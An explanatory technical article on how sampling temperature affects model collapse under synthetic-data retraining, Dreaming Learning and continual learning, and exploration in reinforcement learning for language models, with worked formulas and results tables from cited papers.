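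At T = 1, a steady supply of real data is enough to prevent collapse, however small its share. In *Model non-collapse*, Kanabar and Gastpar (2025) study a dataset that grows in batches. Each sample is either real or drawn from the latest estimate of the distribution, with no label to show which. They look for the minimax error, the smallest worst-case error that any method could guarantee.

If the share of real samples stays above some fixed level, the error shrinks at the same rate as it would with labels. If the share α falls towards zero, a batch of n samples may be worth only about nα² real samples, even though it contains nα. For example, a batch of 10,000 samples with 1% real data contains 100 real samples but may be worth only about one.

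These results assume that synthetic samples are drawn from the estimated distribution without temperature adjustment or truncation. The best methods also use the known share of real data to correct for the synthetic part, which ordinary training does not do.

Away from T = 1, real data competes with the push from temperature. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, extend the earlier equation to a loop that adds μ human samples for every synthetic one. With θ₀ for the human distribution and no training error, the frequencies settle where

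τ(θ) − θ = μ(θ − θ₀)

At T = 1 the left side is zero, so any positive μ brings the frequencies back to θ₀. For a 60/40 split at T = 0.7, the formula gives:

| Human samples per synthetic sample | Share of the more common output |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 60.4% |

Fresh data thus prevents total collapse here, but the rarer output stays underrepresented however long the loop runs.

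The 2026 theorem gives a ratio that guarantees the frequencies will end up near such a balance point. When training is accurate, the required μ is approximately

2 / (T × a × b)

where a is the smallest probability at the balance point and b is the smallest in the human data. A lower temperature therefore requires more human data. For the 60/40 split, the guarantee needs about 18 human samples per synthetic one at T = 0.7 and about 13 at T = 1.

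This ratio of human to synthetic samples is sufficient but may be far higher than necessary. At T = 1, for example, any positive ratio works if training is perfect. The ratio also grows very quickly with the number of outputs. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the smallest probability is at most one in 50,000, so the guarantee at T = 1 requires at least five billion human samples per synthetic one. The theorem also assumes that every output has a positive probability in human data, so it doesn't cover cases where some tokens are impossible.

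An earlier bound required much less human data, but it measured errors by straight-line distance. By that measure, two distributions over many outputs can be very close even if they share no outputs. The newer analysis uses the Fisher–Rao distance, which is always at its maximum when two distributions share no outputs. It is a better test of whether rare outputs survive, although it doesn't yet give a practical method for mixing data.

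### Comparison with current training

Current training rarely resembles a closed loop in which each model learns only from its predecessor's outputs. Seddik and colleagues describe that loop as an unlikely worst case. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later analyses arguing that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and may be lower in realistic training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes mixing in real human data as the standard precaution and warns that relying on only a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile.

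Developers also select which synthetic samples to keep. Sumit and colleagues cite studies in which checking or correcting the samples before training prevented collapse. They also describe ForTIFAI, a method that ignores tokens the model already predicts with high confidence. Models trained this way could tolerate 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

None of the theorems above covers a retraining loop that combines temperature with filtering. Unlike temperature, filtering can remove a common error and keep a rare correct answer. A filter can therefore counteract some of the damage from sharpening or flattening, if it accepts valid rare outputs.

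A poor filter can make the losses worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies organisations, such as hospitals and banks, that cannot pool their data and so judge synthetic samples against their own incomplete records. Qiao and colleagues prove that this selection speeds up collapse. A hospital that had never treated a rare disease might reject accurate synthetic records of it as unrealistic, leaving the next model no examples to learn from. They reduced the loss of diversity by building a shared reference from several organisations without exchanging the raw data.

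## Can training on high-temperature samples prepare a model for new data?

In small experiments, models that trained partly on their own high-temperature samples adapted faster when the data changed. The method, Dreaming Learning, makes rare events look more common than they are. This stops unlikely outputs from becoming almost impossible, so the model has less to unlearn when one becomes common. Neither of the two papers on the method compares it with simpler techniques that have a similar effect.

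### Real steps and dream steps

Londei, Benati and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming Learning*, alternate two kinds of training step. In the first, the model learns to predict the next token of real data in the usual way. In the second, it generates a sequence at a chosen temperature T and then trains on that sequence as if it were data. A later version adds the two losses together:

L = L_real + a × L_dream

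L_dream is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the tokens of its own dream, and a is the weight of the dream loss. The dreams always come from the current model, so they change as it learns.

The motivation for this training comes from the "adjacent possible", an idea of the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman. *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) describes it as everything one step away from what already exists, which small changes or new combinations could produce. Londei and colleagues treat samples drawn at moderately high temperatures as the model's adjacent possible, and expect training on them to prepare the model for real novelties.

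The analogy with Kauffman's account is loose. In his account, each novelty makes further novelties possible, but a language model's vocabulary is fixed, so its high-temperature samples can only recombine existing tokens. Temperature sampling also has no measure of closeness except the model's own probabilities.

### Where the two losses balance

For a single context, it is possible to work out what the combined loss teaches. Write d for the true frequencies and p for the model's probabilities. The gradient of the real loss on the logit of token i is pᵢ − dᵢ. Training treats the dream as fixed data, so the gradient of the dream loss is pᵢ − tempered(p)ᵢ, multiplied by a. Setting the sum to zero gives

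p = (d + a × tempered(p)) / (1 + a)

At T = 1 the tempered distribution is p itself, so the solution is p = d. With two possible outcomes and a = 0.8, the rarer outcome settles at these probabilities:

| Dream temperature | True rate 0% | True rate 1% | True rate 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 6.3% | 7.7% | 17.0% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 17.1% | 23.5% |
| Very high | 22.2% | 22.8% | 27.8% |

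The method protects rare events by overstating their probability. At T = 1.5, the model gives a one-in-a-hundred event a probability of 7.7%. An event that never happens gets almost as much, 6.3%, because the softmax leaves it a tiny probability, which grows until the two losses balance.

While the true rate stays at 1%, overstating it adds about 0.05 nats to the dreaming model's average loss per prediction. But if the event becomes common, the dreaming model's loss on each occurrence is 2.6 nats at first, compared with 4.6 for a model that had learned the old rate exactly. The dreaming model initially has the lower average loss if the new rate is above about 3.3%.

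The formula assumes that real data and high-temperature samples share the same contexts. That is roughly true of a process where only the current state matters, but a language model's high-temperature samples soon turn into text that no person would write. The network could then learn to spread its probability after gibberish while staying confident after normal text, which would reduce both the overstatement and the protection.

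### Recovery after a sudden change

Londei and colleagues first tested the method on Markov chains, which move between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They trained a network to predict one chain, then replaced the chain's transition probabilities and measured how long the loss took to approach its new lower limit.

The researchers made 640 runs at each dream temperature, ten for every pairing of eight entropy levels before the change with eight after it. Near T = 1.5, the ordinary network took on average more than twice as long to recover as the dreaming one. The dreaming network's advantage shrank at higher temperatures, where the dreams approach uniform noise.

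The balance formula can explain a peak above 1, since a moderate temperature keeps some probability on unlikely transitions without overwhelming the real data, but not why the advantage already began to appear at T = 0.5, where dreaming should sharpen the model's predictions. Each dream step is an extra weight update, and Londei and colleagues report no control in which the ordinary network made the same number of updates, so some of the speed may come from the additional training.

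Londei and colleagues want a model to learn new data without losing the old, but they measured only how fast the network learned the new chain.

### Sixteen books in a row

In the second test, Londei and colleagues joined 16 public-domain books into one sequence of about 3.1 million words and trained a four-layer LSTM on it. The loss jumped at the start of each new book, as the style, characters and setting changed. The network trained with dreams at T = 3 reached a lower loss than the ordinary network on both the training books and three other books.

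Each network then generated about 3 million words, which the researchers compared with the real text on two measures. The Hurst exponent describes long-range memory in a sequence. It is 0.5 when distant parts are unrelated and rises towards 1 as they become more correlated. The Heaps exponent describes how fast new words keep appearing.

| Text | Hurst exponent | Heaps exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Real books | 0.710 | 0.540 |
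| Ordinary network | 0.601 | 0.453 |
| Dreaming network | 0.662 | 0.549 |

With these Heaps exponents, a text ten times as long would have about 3.5 times as many different words for both the real books and the dreaming network, and about 2.8 times as many for the ordinary network.

Londei and colleagues report a 29% improvement in correlation but don't show the calculation. The figure matches the rise in the Hurst exponent (0.061) divided by the amount by which real text's exponent exceeds 0.5 (0.210). The exponent itself rose by 10%, and dreaming closed 56% of the gap to real text.

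Sampling temperature alone might account for part of the result. In *Natural Language Statistical Features of LSTM-generated Texts*, an ordinary LSTM matched the Heaps exponent of its training books at a temperature between 0.8 and 0.9, and its long-range correlations also changed with temperature. Londei and colleagues could have sampled their ordinary network at several temperatures to see whether it matched the dreaming network. Changing the temperature might not have been enough, though, because the dreaming network improved on both vocabulary growth and long-range correlations. A higher temperature should bring in new words faster, but if anything it should weaken long-range correlations.

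A higher Hurst exponent isn't always better, either. In *A Tale of Two Structures*, Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025) measured it on the surprise of each successive token in texts by Gemini 1.0 Pro, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. At T = 1, texts from the base versions of these models tended to have higher exponents than human texts, and higher exponents were associated with lower quality ratings from an AI judge. A text that repeats one word forever would also have a very high exponent. The increase in the 16-book test is an improvement only because the ordinary LSTM's exponent was too low.

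### An eigenvalue view of collapse

In *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2026) apply the method to model collapse. They track it using the eigenvalues of a Markov chain's transition matrix, the table of probabilities for moving between states.

The largest eigenvalue is always 1. The size of the second largest shows how slowly the influence of the chain's current state fades. If the weather is either sunny or rainy and has a 20% chance of changing each day, the second eigenvalue is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the influence of today's weather on the forecast shrinks by 40% each day.

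Sampling at T = 0.7 and fitting a new model exactly to the samples cuts the chance of a change to 12.1% and raises the eigenvalue to 0.76. If each round's samples replace the training data, after five rounds the weather changes about once in 3,800 days and the eigenvalue is 0.9995. In a larger chain, repeated sharpening makes each state lead to a single next state. The chain ends up in a fixed cycle, states outside it stop appearing, and more eigenvalues approach 1 in absolute value.

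Dreaming (training on high-temperature samples) sets a minimum for the transition probabilities. If every transition among n states has a probability of at least c, every eigenvalue of the transition matrix except the first has a magnitude of at most 1 − nc. With ten states and a minimum of 1%, this limit is 0.9.

Benati and colleagues tested this on a ten-state chain. They began with 20,000 real states, and each generation added 5,000 more produced by the current model at T = 0.7. Over 5,000 generations, the second to fifth eigenvalues of the ordinary model rose towards 1. With dreams at T = 1.5 and a = 0.8, they stayed roughly constant, but below their true values.

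The balance formula predicts that error. In the weather example, a dreaming model would put the chance of a change at 25.8% instead of 20%, so it would change state too often and the eigenvalue would fall from 0.6 to 0.48. Benati and colleagues also found that dreaming reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's long-run state frequencies and the true ones by a factor of more than 100. But that comparison doesn't take into account the order of the states, where the eigenvalues show the error.

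Dreaming also may not preserve the original frequencies indefinitely. The dataset in this experiment grew about 1,250-fold. If training were exact, the balance formula and the earlier equation for accumulating data imply that this growth would have moved a 60/40 split to about 67/33 with dreaming and beyond 98/2 without it. If the loop with dreaming ran forever, every unequal split would end near 85/15, whether it began at 60/40 or 99/1. The model would still produce both outputs, but their frequencies would no longer show how common each had been.

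### The same loop with language models

Benati and colleagues repeated the loop with an LSTM trained on three novels. Without dreaming, the loss rose about 90 times as fast with samples from T = 0.7 as with samples from T = 1. With dreams at T = 3, the loss stayed flat in both cases.

The dreaming LSTM also had a lower loss before any retraining on generated text, which suggests a more ordinary benefit from discouraging overconfidence. The training set had about 600,000 words and a vocabulary of 43,000, so many words must have been very rare, and a network can easily become too confident on so little text. Reducing that overconfidence would help whether or not the network later trained on its own output.

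The results for GPT-2 were much less reassuring. Benati and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version on web text, fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, and then ran 15 rounds of generating samples at T = 0.8 and retraining on them. Perplexity on real articles reached about 1,960 without dreaming and 980 with it. It had been roughly twice as high without dreaming since about the fifth round.

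A perplexity of 980 means that the model predicts real text about as well as a uniform guess among 980 tokens. Both models had degraded badly, and dreaming slowed the decline but did not stop it. Perplexity penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a model that only spreads its probability across more tokens will score better. Raising the evaluation temperature of the ordinary model would have shown how much of its loss came from excess confidence and how much from lost knowledge, but Benati and colleagues report no such test.

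The GPT-2 runs used a dream temperature of only 1.1, with a = 0.5. The balance formula suggests why hotter dreams could harm a model with a large vocabulary. In a context with one right token and 50,000 impossible ones, the formula would give the impossible tokens a combined probability of about 6% at T = 1.1 and 32% at T = 1.5. The actual shares may be smaller, because dreams and real text have different contexts. The LSTM's good results at T = 3 would be hard to explain if the formula held there.

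Finding good settings also takes a lot of computation. The useful ranges were 1 to 3 for the dream temperature and 0.3 to 1 for the weight, and the best pair differed between experiments. For GPT-2, a full search would have taken 88 runs of the loop. Benati and colleagues spent about 36 GPU-hours on a partial search and ran most of the settings they tried only once. They call tuning the main obstacle to using the method on larger models, and estimate that dreaming roughly doubles the computation needed for generation at each step.

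### Cheaper ways to keep a model from overconfidence

Two older techniques also flatten a model's probabilities, and neither requires it to generate anything. *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) writes them as extra terms in the loss, with u for the uniform distribution, H for entropy and β for the strength:

label smoothing: L_real + β × KL(u‖p)

confidence penalty: L_real − β × H(p)

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are both closely related to dreaming. For a single context, label smoothing balances at (d + βu)/(1 + β), and the dreaming formula gives the same result at a very high temperature. The last row of the earlier table is therefore label smoothing with β = 0.8. Near T = 1, the gradient of the dream loss is approximately that of a confidence penalty with β = a(1 − 1/T), which is about 0.045 for the GPT-2 settings.

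Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, tested both techniques on six benchmarks, including language modelling, translation and speech recognition. Both improved strong models without changes to other settings. Neither Londei and colleagues nor Benati and colleagues include them as baselines. Londei and colleagues argue that comparison with standard data augmentation would be inadequate because those methods assume that data does not change over time, but a developer can use label smoothing on a changing sequence.

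Dreaming might still have an advantage over label smoothing. Label smoothing moves all tokens towards the same probability, while a moderate dream temperature gives more weight to tokens that are already likely under the model. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) found in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* that targets tailored to each example often worked better than uniform smoothing in their experiments. Dreaming also trains the model in contexts that the real data lacks.

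Label smoothing may also be a weak alternative to dreaming in some language models. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that label smoothing helps preserve calibration during fine-tuning, but appears ineffective in models with a large vocabulary and a small internal representation. A direct comparison would show whether dreaming works better in these models.

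### Learning new data without losing the old

Self-generated samples can also protect what a model already knows, if they come from a frozen copy made before the new training. The copy's probabilities stay fixed while the model changes, so training on its samples pulls the model back toward them. Samples drawn at T = 1 from the current model don't have this effect, because the average gradient from training on them is zero.

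In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) sample from such a copy without raising the temperature. While the model learns the new data, an extra loss penalises any change in its predictions on these samples. They trained a small transformer on addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition, one after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed, but with the self-generated samples it forgot none of them.

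The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which learned to write code in Verilog, a language for describing hardware, with almost no loss on tests of science and general knowledge. The samples also let models train at a high learning rate, and so adapt quickly, without the forgetting this usually causes. But models that had already used most of their capacity could not absorb new information without overwriting some of the old.

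High temperature can still be useful for choosing the contexts a model trains on. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model learn 100 sets of questions and answers in sequence. Before each new set, a frozen copy of the model generated 300 sequences at T = 1.5 with top-p at 0.9. The model then learned to match the copy's full probability distribution at every position, instead of treating the sampled tokens as correct. High-temperature sampling can therefore expose the model to unusual contexts without teaching it that the unusual tokens were likely.

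Adding these samples raised the share of answers the model still knew at the end by 9.5 to 19.3 percentage points, averaged over combinations with other methods. The best all-round combination retained 34.9%, compared with 1.2% for plain sequential training. The search selected a sampling temperature of 1.5 over 1.0, but the paper does not measure that choice's contribution separately. With every method, the model also lost a substantial part of its general ability in mathematics and other subjects.

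Another way to keep a model from learning errors from high-temperature samples is to filter them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) also calls its procedure dreaming, but it trains only on the generated samples most likely to improve the model. It gets variety by sending part of the computation through randomly chosen sections of the network. Dreaming Learning doesn't filter its samples, so an impossible sequence counts as much in its loss as a plausible new one.

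## How does temperature affect exploration in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the sampling temperature determines how often a model tries approaches to which it currently gives low probability. Training can reinforce a rare correct approach only after the model has sampled it. The model mostly repeats what it already does if the temperature is too low, while most attempts fail if it is too high, leaving few successes to learn from. In one comparison of three temperatures, 0.85 worked better than 0.6 or 1.0, but the best value depends on the model.

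### Policies, rollouts and rewards

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains how the terms of reinforcement learning apply to language models. The model is the policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. An action is the choice of the next token, and a rollout is one complete answer. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Exploitation means repeating what has already earned rewards, and exploration means trying alternatives that might earn more.

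A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of rollouts for each problem and gives each rollout an advantage:

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes tokens more likely in rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely in rollouts with a negative one. If one of 16 rollouts is correct, its advantage is about 3.9, and each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the group has no effect on the model. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) calls this a fundamental limitation, because training stalls on problems for which the model never samples a correct solution.

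### Why a policy learns rare good actions slowly

The simplest case is a single choice with one reward. Action i has probability pᵢ = softmax(z)ᵢ and reward rᵢ, so the expected reward is J = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. Raising the logit zᵢ slightly changes pᵢ at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other pⱼ at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. Adding up the effects on J gives

∂J/∂zᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J)

An action's expected update is therefore proportional to its probability. If only one approach is correct, its logit rises at a rate of 0.0099 when its probability is 1% and at 0.25, about 25 times as fast, when its probability is 50%. The difference in how fast the probability itself grows is even larger, because the same change in a logit has less effect on a small probability. With two possible approaches, the correct one's probability grows about 640 times as fast at 50% as at 1%.

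These are averages, and real training uses small groups. With 16 rollouts per group, an approach with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups (1 − 0.99^16), and one with a probability of 5% appears in about 56%. If the policy attempts each problem with one group per pass through the data, it finds the 1% approach in about one pass in seven and the 5% approach in about one in two.

Raising the temperature can produce that increase. Suppose the approach depends on one token that has a single alternative and a 1% probability at temperature 1. Raising the temperature to 1.56 increases the token's probability to 5%. Lowering it to 0.6 cuts the probability to about 0.05%, and the approach then appears in fewer than 1% of groups.

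Raising the temperature makes a model try rare approaches more often, but it also causes errors in the rest of the answer. Suppose that raising the temperature from 1 to 1.56 increases the share of rollouts that try a rare approach from 1% to 5%, but lowers the chance of completing it correctly from 90% to 10%. The share of rollouts that succeed with that approach then falls from 0.9% to 0.5%. The best temperature for exploration is therefore the one that produces the most useful successes, which may be well below the one that produces the most variety.

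A developer can limit the damage by raising the temperature only on hard problems. In *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the model first makes a small number of attempts at a problem, such as five. If they all fail, it makes about 20 more at a temperature of 1.2. The method discards the failures from this extra round, more than 95% of its samples, and trains repeatedly on the successes. On four tests of mathematical reasoning about images, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 55.1%, compared with 54.2% for GRPO. The experiment combined extra attempts, filtering and repeated training, so it does not show how much the temperature contributed.

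### Entropy collapse

The gradient formula also explains why policies lose variety. Suppose a policy chooses two correct approaches with probabilities of 60% and 10%, and a wrong one with probability 30%. The expected reward is 0.7, so the updates for the correct approaches are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Both logits rise, but the more common approach's logit rises six times as fast. The ratio between their probabilities keeps growing as long as some rollouts fail, even though both approaches earn the same reward.

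Researchers call the rapid loss of variety during training entropy collapse. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that gives its approximate speed for a simplified policy with separate logits in every context:

change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log p, A)

where η is the size of the update and the covariance is over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the likelier actions tend to have the higher advantages, and it rises when a rare action turns out to be good. A model that already solves many problems mostly receives rewards for likely actions, so its entropy usually falls. Lower entropy then makes it less likely to sample the rare successes that would raise it again.

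### When rollouts and updates use different temperatures

A program can draw rollouts at one temperature and compute their probabilities at another, and this mismatch distorts the update. Suppose the rollouts come from the tempered probabilities q, but training adjusts the ordinary probabilities p. In a given context, write Qᵢ for the expected reward after token i, V for the average of Qᵢ under q, and J for the average reward over all the problem's rollouts. Before division by the standard deviation, the expected update to logit i is

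qᵢ(Qᵢ − V) + (qᵢ − pᵢ)(V − J)

The first term favours tokens that lead to better results. The second term does not depend on which token is better. It pulls the model's probabilities towards the tempered ones in contexts with above-average prospects, and pushes them away in contexts with below-average prospects. It disappears when p and q are equal.

One remedy is to compute the probabilities in the update at the rollout temperature too, so that training improves the tempered policy. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by storing the temperature of every sampled token and dividing the logits by it again during the update. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) varies the temperature from token to token and compares updates that match those temperatures with updates at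 a fixed temperature. Matching them gave better results and steadier training, especially early on.

Another remedy keeps p as the target and applies the importance sampling described earlier, multiplying each token's update by p/q. For a single choice, this gives exactly the same average update as rollouts at T = 1. A token whose probability rises from 1% to 5% under the higher temperature gets a weight of 0.2, so it appears five times as often, but each update is scaled to a fifth. The higher temperature therefore no longer speeds up learning on average, although fewer groups end without a success.

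Importance sampling gives weights above 1 to tokens that the sampler draws too rarely, and a few large weights can destabilise training. *Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore caps the weights, a technique called truncated importance sampling. The paper's method, which changes the temperature within each answer, improved pass@16 even without this correction, but lasting gains in the worst of 16 answers required it.

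### Choosing a fixed rollout temperature

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, compared three rollout temperatures on a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1. They trained it on mathematics problems and tested it on mathematics (AIME) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The entropy figures are per token and use the tempered probabilities:

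| Rollout temperature | Entropy during training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 62.0% | 48.4% | 43.8% |
| 0.6 | Starts near 0.15, stays below 0.2 | 64.6% | 52.4% | 45.6% |
| 0.85 | Rises from 0.26 to 0.38 | 67.6% | 56.8% | 47.1% |
| 1.0 | Falls from 0.40 to 0.22 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 45.7% |

At a temperature of 0.6, the model explored too little. At 1.0, early rewards were about 3–4% lower than at 0.85, and entropy then fell by almost half. Liu and colleagues suspect that the low rewards discouraged exploration and led the model to sharpen its probabilities. At 0.85, rewards were high enough for exploration to continue, and entropy rose.

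The best temperature for training differed from the best temperature for use. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored slightly better on average at 0.6 than at 0.85, and Liu and colleagues kept 0.6 as their default evaluation temperature. A temperature that slightly lowers rollout accuracy can still be worth using in training if it produces better training data.

From several trials, Liu and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for choosing a temperature that keeps the tempered entropy near 0.3. A rule about entropy should transfer better between models than a fixed temperature, because one model can be much more certain than another at T = 1. The evidence for exactly 0.3 is limited, because the entropy of the run at temperature 1.0 also passed through that value as it fell, and the run's final AIME 2025 score was only 0.1 points below the best. A temperature of 0.6 had a clearer disadvantage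 of three points on AIME 2024 and more than four on AIME 2025.

### Changing the temperature during training

#### Annealing within an answer

Yang and colleagues start each answer at a high temperature and lower it as the answer grows. Early tokens often settle the general approach, while later ones carry it out, so a random choice near the end is more likely to cause an error than to reveal a new method. The temperature for token t is

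T(t) = max(1 + T_max − e^(t/d), T_min)

where d controls the speed of cooling. In most of the experiments, T_max was 1.2 and T_min was 0.1. The value of d starts at 25 and grows by 5 with each training step, because answers tend to get longer. After 100 steps, the temperature falls below 1 at about token 96 and reaches its minimum at about token 390. A few template tokens at the start stay at T = 1.

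In support of the idea, Yang and colleagues show that entropy falls with position when Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers multiple-choice questions. They also found that branching early gave better majority-vote answers than branching late. However, Cao and colleagues found that entropy rose with position when base models wrote long continuations at T = 1.

Annealing gave a higher pass@16 than fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 on two models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and on a 7-billion-parameter model with a minimum temperature of 0.8. For the larger model, very low temperatures could produce plausible but wrong solutions. The advantage of annealing was smaller with 16 rollouts per problem than with fewer, probably because more rollouts include more of the rare approaches at any temperature.

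#### Several temperatures at once

Zhuang and colleagues spread each problem's rollouts over several temperatures so that developers don't have to find the best one in advance. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with temperatures of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The mixture matched the fastest single temperature at first and overtook it after about 95 steps.

The method tolerated very poorly chosen temperatures. When one temperature was 1.0 and the other four were between 1.8 and 2.1, the model matched the best single-temperature result. When the other four were between 2.8 and 3.1, it scored 51%, compared with 56% for the best single temperature. A few sensible rollouts seem to be enough to guide training, although the others waste computation.

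Zhuang and colleagues also tried a higher temperature at positions where the model is uncertain and a lower one elsewhere. Their results on the AIME competitions were:

| Training | AIME 2024, average accuracy | AIME 2024, pass@256 | AIME 2025, average accuracy | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 9.3% | 56.0% | 5.8% | 44.4% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 18.0% | 54.8% | 9.9% | 51.7% |
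| Fixed at 1.2 | 17.5% | 57.4% | 10.6% | 53.3% |
| Set by each token's uncertainty | 23.5% | 55.4% | 11.5% | 40.5% |

The token-level method had the best average accuracy but the lowest pass@256 on AIME 2025. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger exploration. This explanation is strange because exploration should usually help a model solve more problems when it has many attempts. The drop is only three or four of the 30 problems. In a separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the method performed well for about 100 steps, but its performance then fell sharply while training rewards still looked normal.

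#### Learning the temperature

Zhou and colleagues let the model learn its own temperature. Before each token, a small extra network uses the model's internal state to determine whether to change the temperature and, if so, samples a new value between 0.6 and 1.5. Training alternates between the extra network and the language model, and both learn from whether the final answer was correct.

The table shows results for two base versions of Qwen3 trained on mathematics. Average accuracy covers six benchmarks and pass@8 covers three. Each model also used its training method's temperature settings during the test:

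| Rollout temperature | 1.7B, average | 1.7B, pass@8 | 4B, average | 4B, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27.7% | 57.7% | 37.6% | 68.0% |
| 1.0 | 28.9% | 56.1% | 38.5% | 68.4% |
| 1.2 | 29.4% | 59.6% | 39.6% | 68.2% |
| Annealed from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 68.8% |
| Learned, one per answer | 28.3% | 59.4% | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Learned, per token | 30.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 73.5% |

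In this test, annealing was no more than 0.1 points better on average accuracy than a fixed temperature of 1.2, while the learned policy was 1.1 and 1.3 points better than the fixed temperature. The learned policy's larger lead in pass@8 on the 4-billion-parameter model, 4.3 points over the next best method, is less certain because about nine tenths of it comes from two extra problems on each of two small benchmarks. The test also doesn't separate the effects of better training and better sampling, because the model was still using the learned temperatures when it answered.

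The learned temperatures were higher on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower during calculations and in final answers. On average they fell as an answer progressed, which supports the reasoning behind annealing. Across three benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 50.8% when it could choose when to change the temperature, 49.4% with one temperature per prompt, and 47.9% with a new temperature chosen at every token.

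### The entropy bonus, also called temperature

Researchers use "temperature" for another setting in reinforcement learning, the weight of an entropy bonus. Thilges, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching*, give the standard form in work on robot control. Training maximises

expected reward + α × entropy

and α is the temperature. If Qᵢ is the fixed value of action i, the best policy gives it a probability proportional to exp(Qᵢ/α), which is a softmax at temperature α.

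A rollout temperature changes how a program samples from the current logits, whereas an entropy bonus changes which logits training favors. When more certain choices earn higher rewards, training pushes the network to scale up its logits, which can cancel the rollout temperature. Scaling up the logits can't cancel an entropy bonus, because it reduces the bonus.

The right entropy weight α depends on the number of alternatives. Suppose one token earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. With α = 0.1 and a single wrong token, the best policy chooses the right one 99.995% of the time. With 50,000 wrong tokens, the same α lowers that to 31%, because the policy can gain much more entropy by spreading probability over the vocabulary. Halving α to 0.05 raises it to 99.99%.

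Tuning α automatically means choosing a target entropy and adjusting the weight to stay near it. A simple rule is

log α ← log α + c × (target entropy − measured entropy)

With a target of 0.3 and c = 1, a measured entropy of 0.2 raises α by about 11%, and a measured entropy of 0.5 lowers it by about 18%. The bonus therefore grows when the policy is collapsing and shrinks when its outputs become too random. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe an adaptive scheme like this for language models.

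The developer still has to choose the target entropy, and the model can reach it through the wrong kind of variety. Yang, Jiang and colleagues point out that many different token sequences can follow the same line of reasoning, so entropy may reflect variety in wording more than in method. They also cite strong results both with and without an entropy bonus. Some methods apply the bonus only at positions where the model is already uncertain.

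### Trading pass@1 for pass@k

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, study a temperature that works more like the entropy bonus. They define a token's value as the chance of reaching a correct answer if every later token is chosen uniformly at random. A token with a value above zero can still lead to a correct answer, so always choosing the highest-value token reaches a correct answer whenever one exists. To keep several solutions available, the policy instead chooses tokens with probability proportional to exp(value/ρ), where ρ is the temperature.

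For real text, the exact values would be far too small to measure because random tokens almost never form a correct solution. The practical method sets a token's value equal to ρ × (log new probability − log old probability). For a token with a value of 0.5, the training target is then 1.65 times its old probability at ρ = 1 and e^50 times its old probability at ρ = 0.01. Actual updates don't go that far, but a lower ρ pushes the policy much harder towards whatever has just succeeded.

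Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with different values of ρ and tested on three mathematics competitions. A value of 0.01 improved pass@1 but reduced pass@k, because the policy became nearly deterministic. At ρ = 4, the entropy stayed constant and performance suffered. The other experiments used ρ = 1. On a simpler arithmetic task, ρ = 0.001 made training severely unstable. The listed rollout temperature was a separate setting, fixed at 0.6.

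### Does training reach solutions the base model could not?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. A softmax gives every solution some probability, so the dispute is about which solutions training can find in practice. If a solution has a probability of one in a million, sampling 16 rollouts in each of 100 passes has only a 0.16% chance of finding it. But training on other problems might raise that probability first, and the disagreement is largely about how often this happens.

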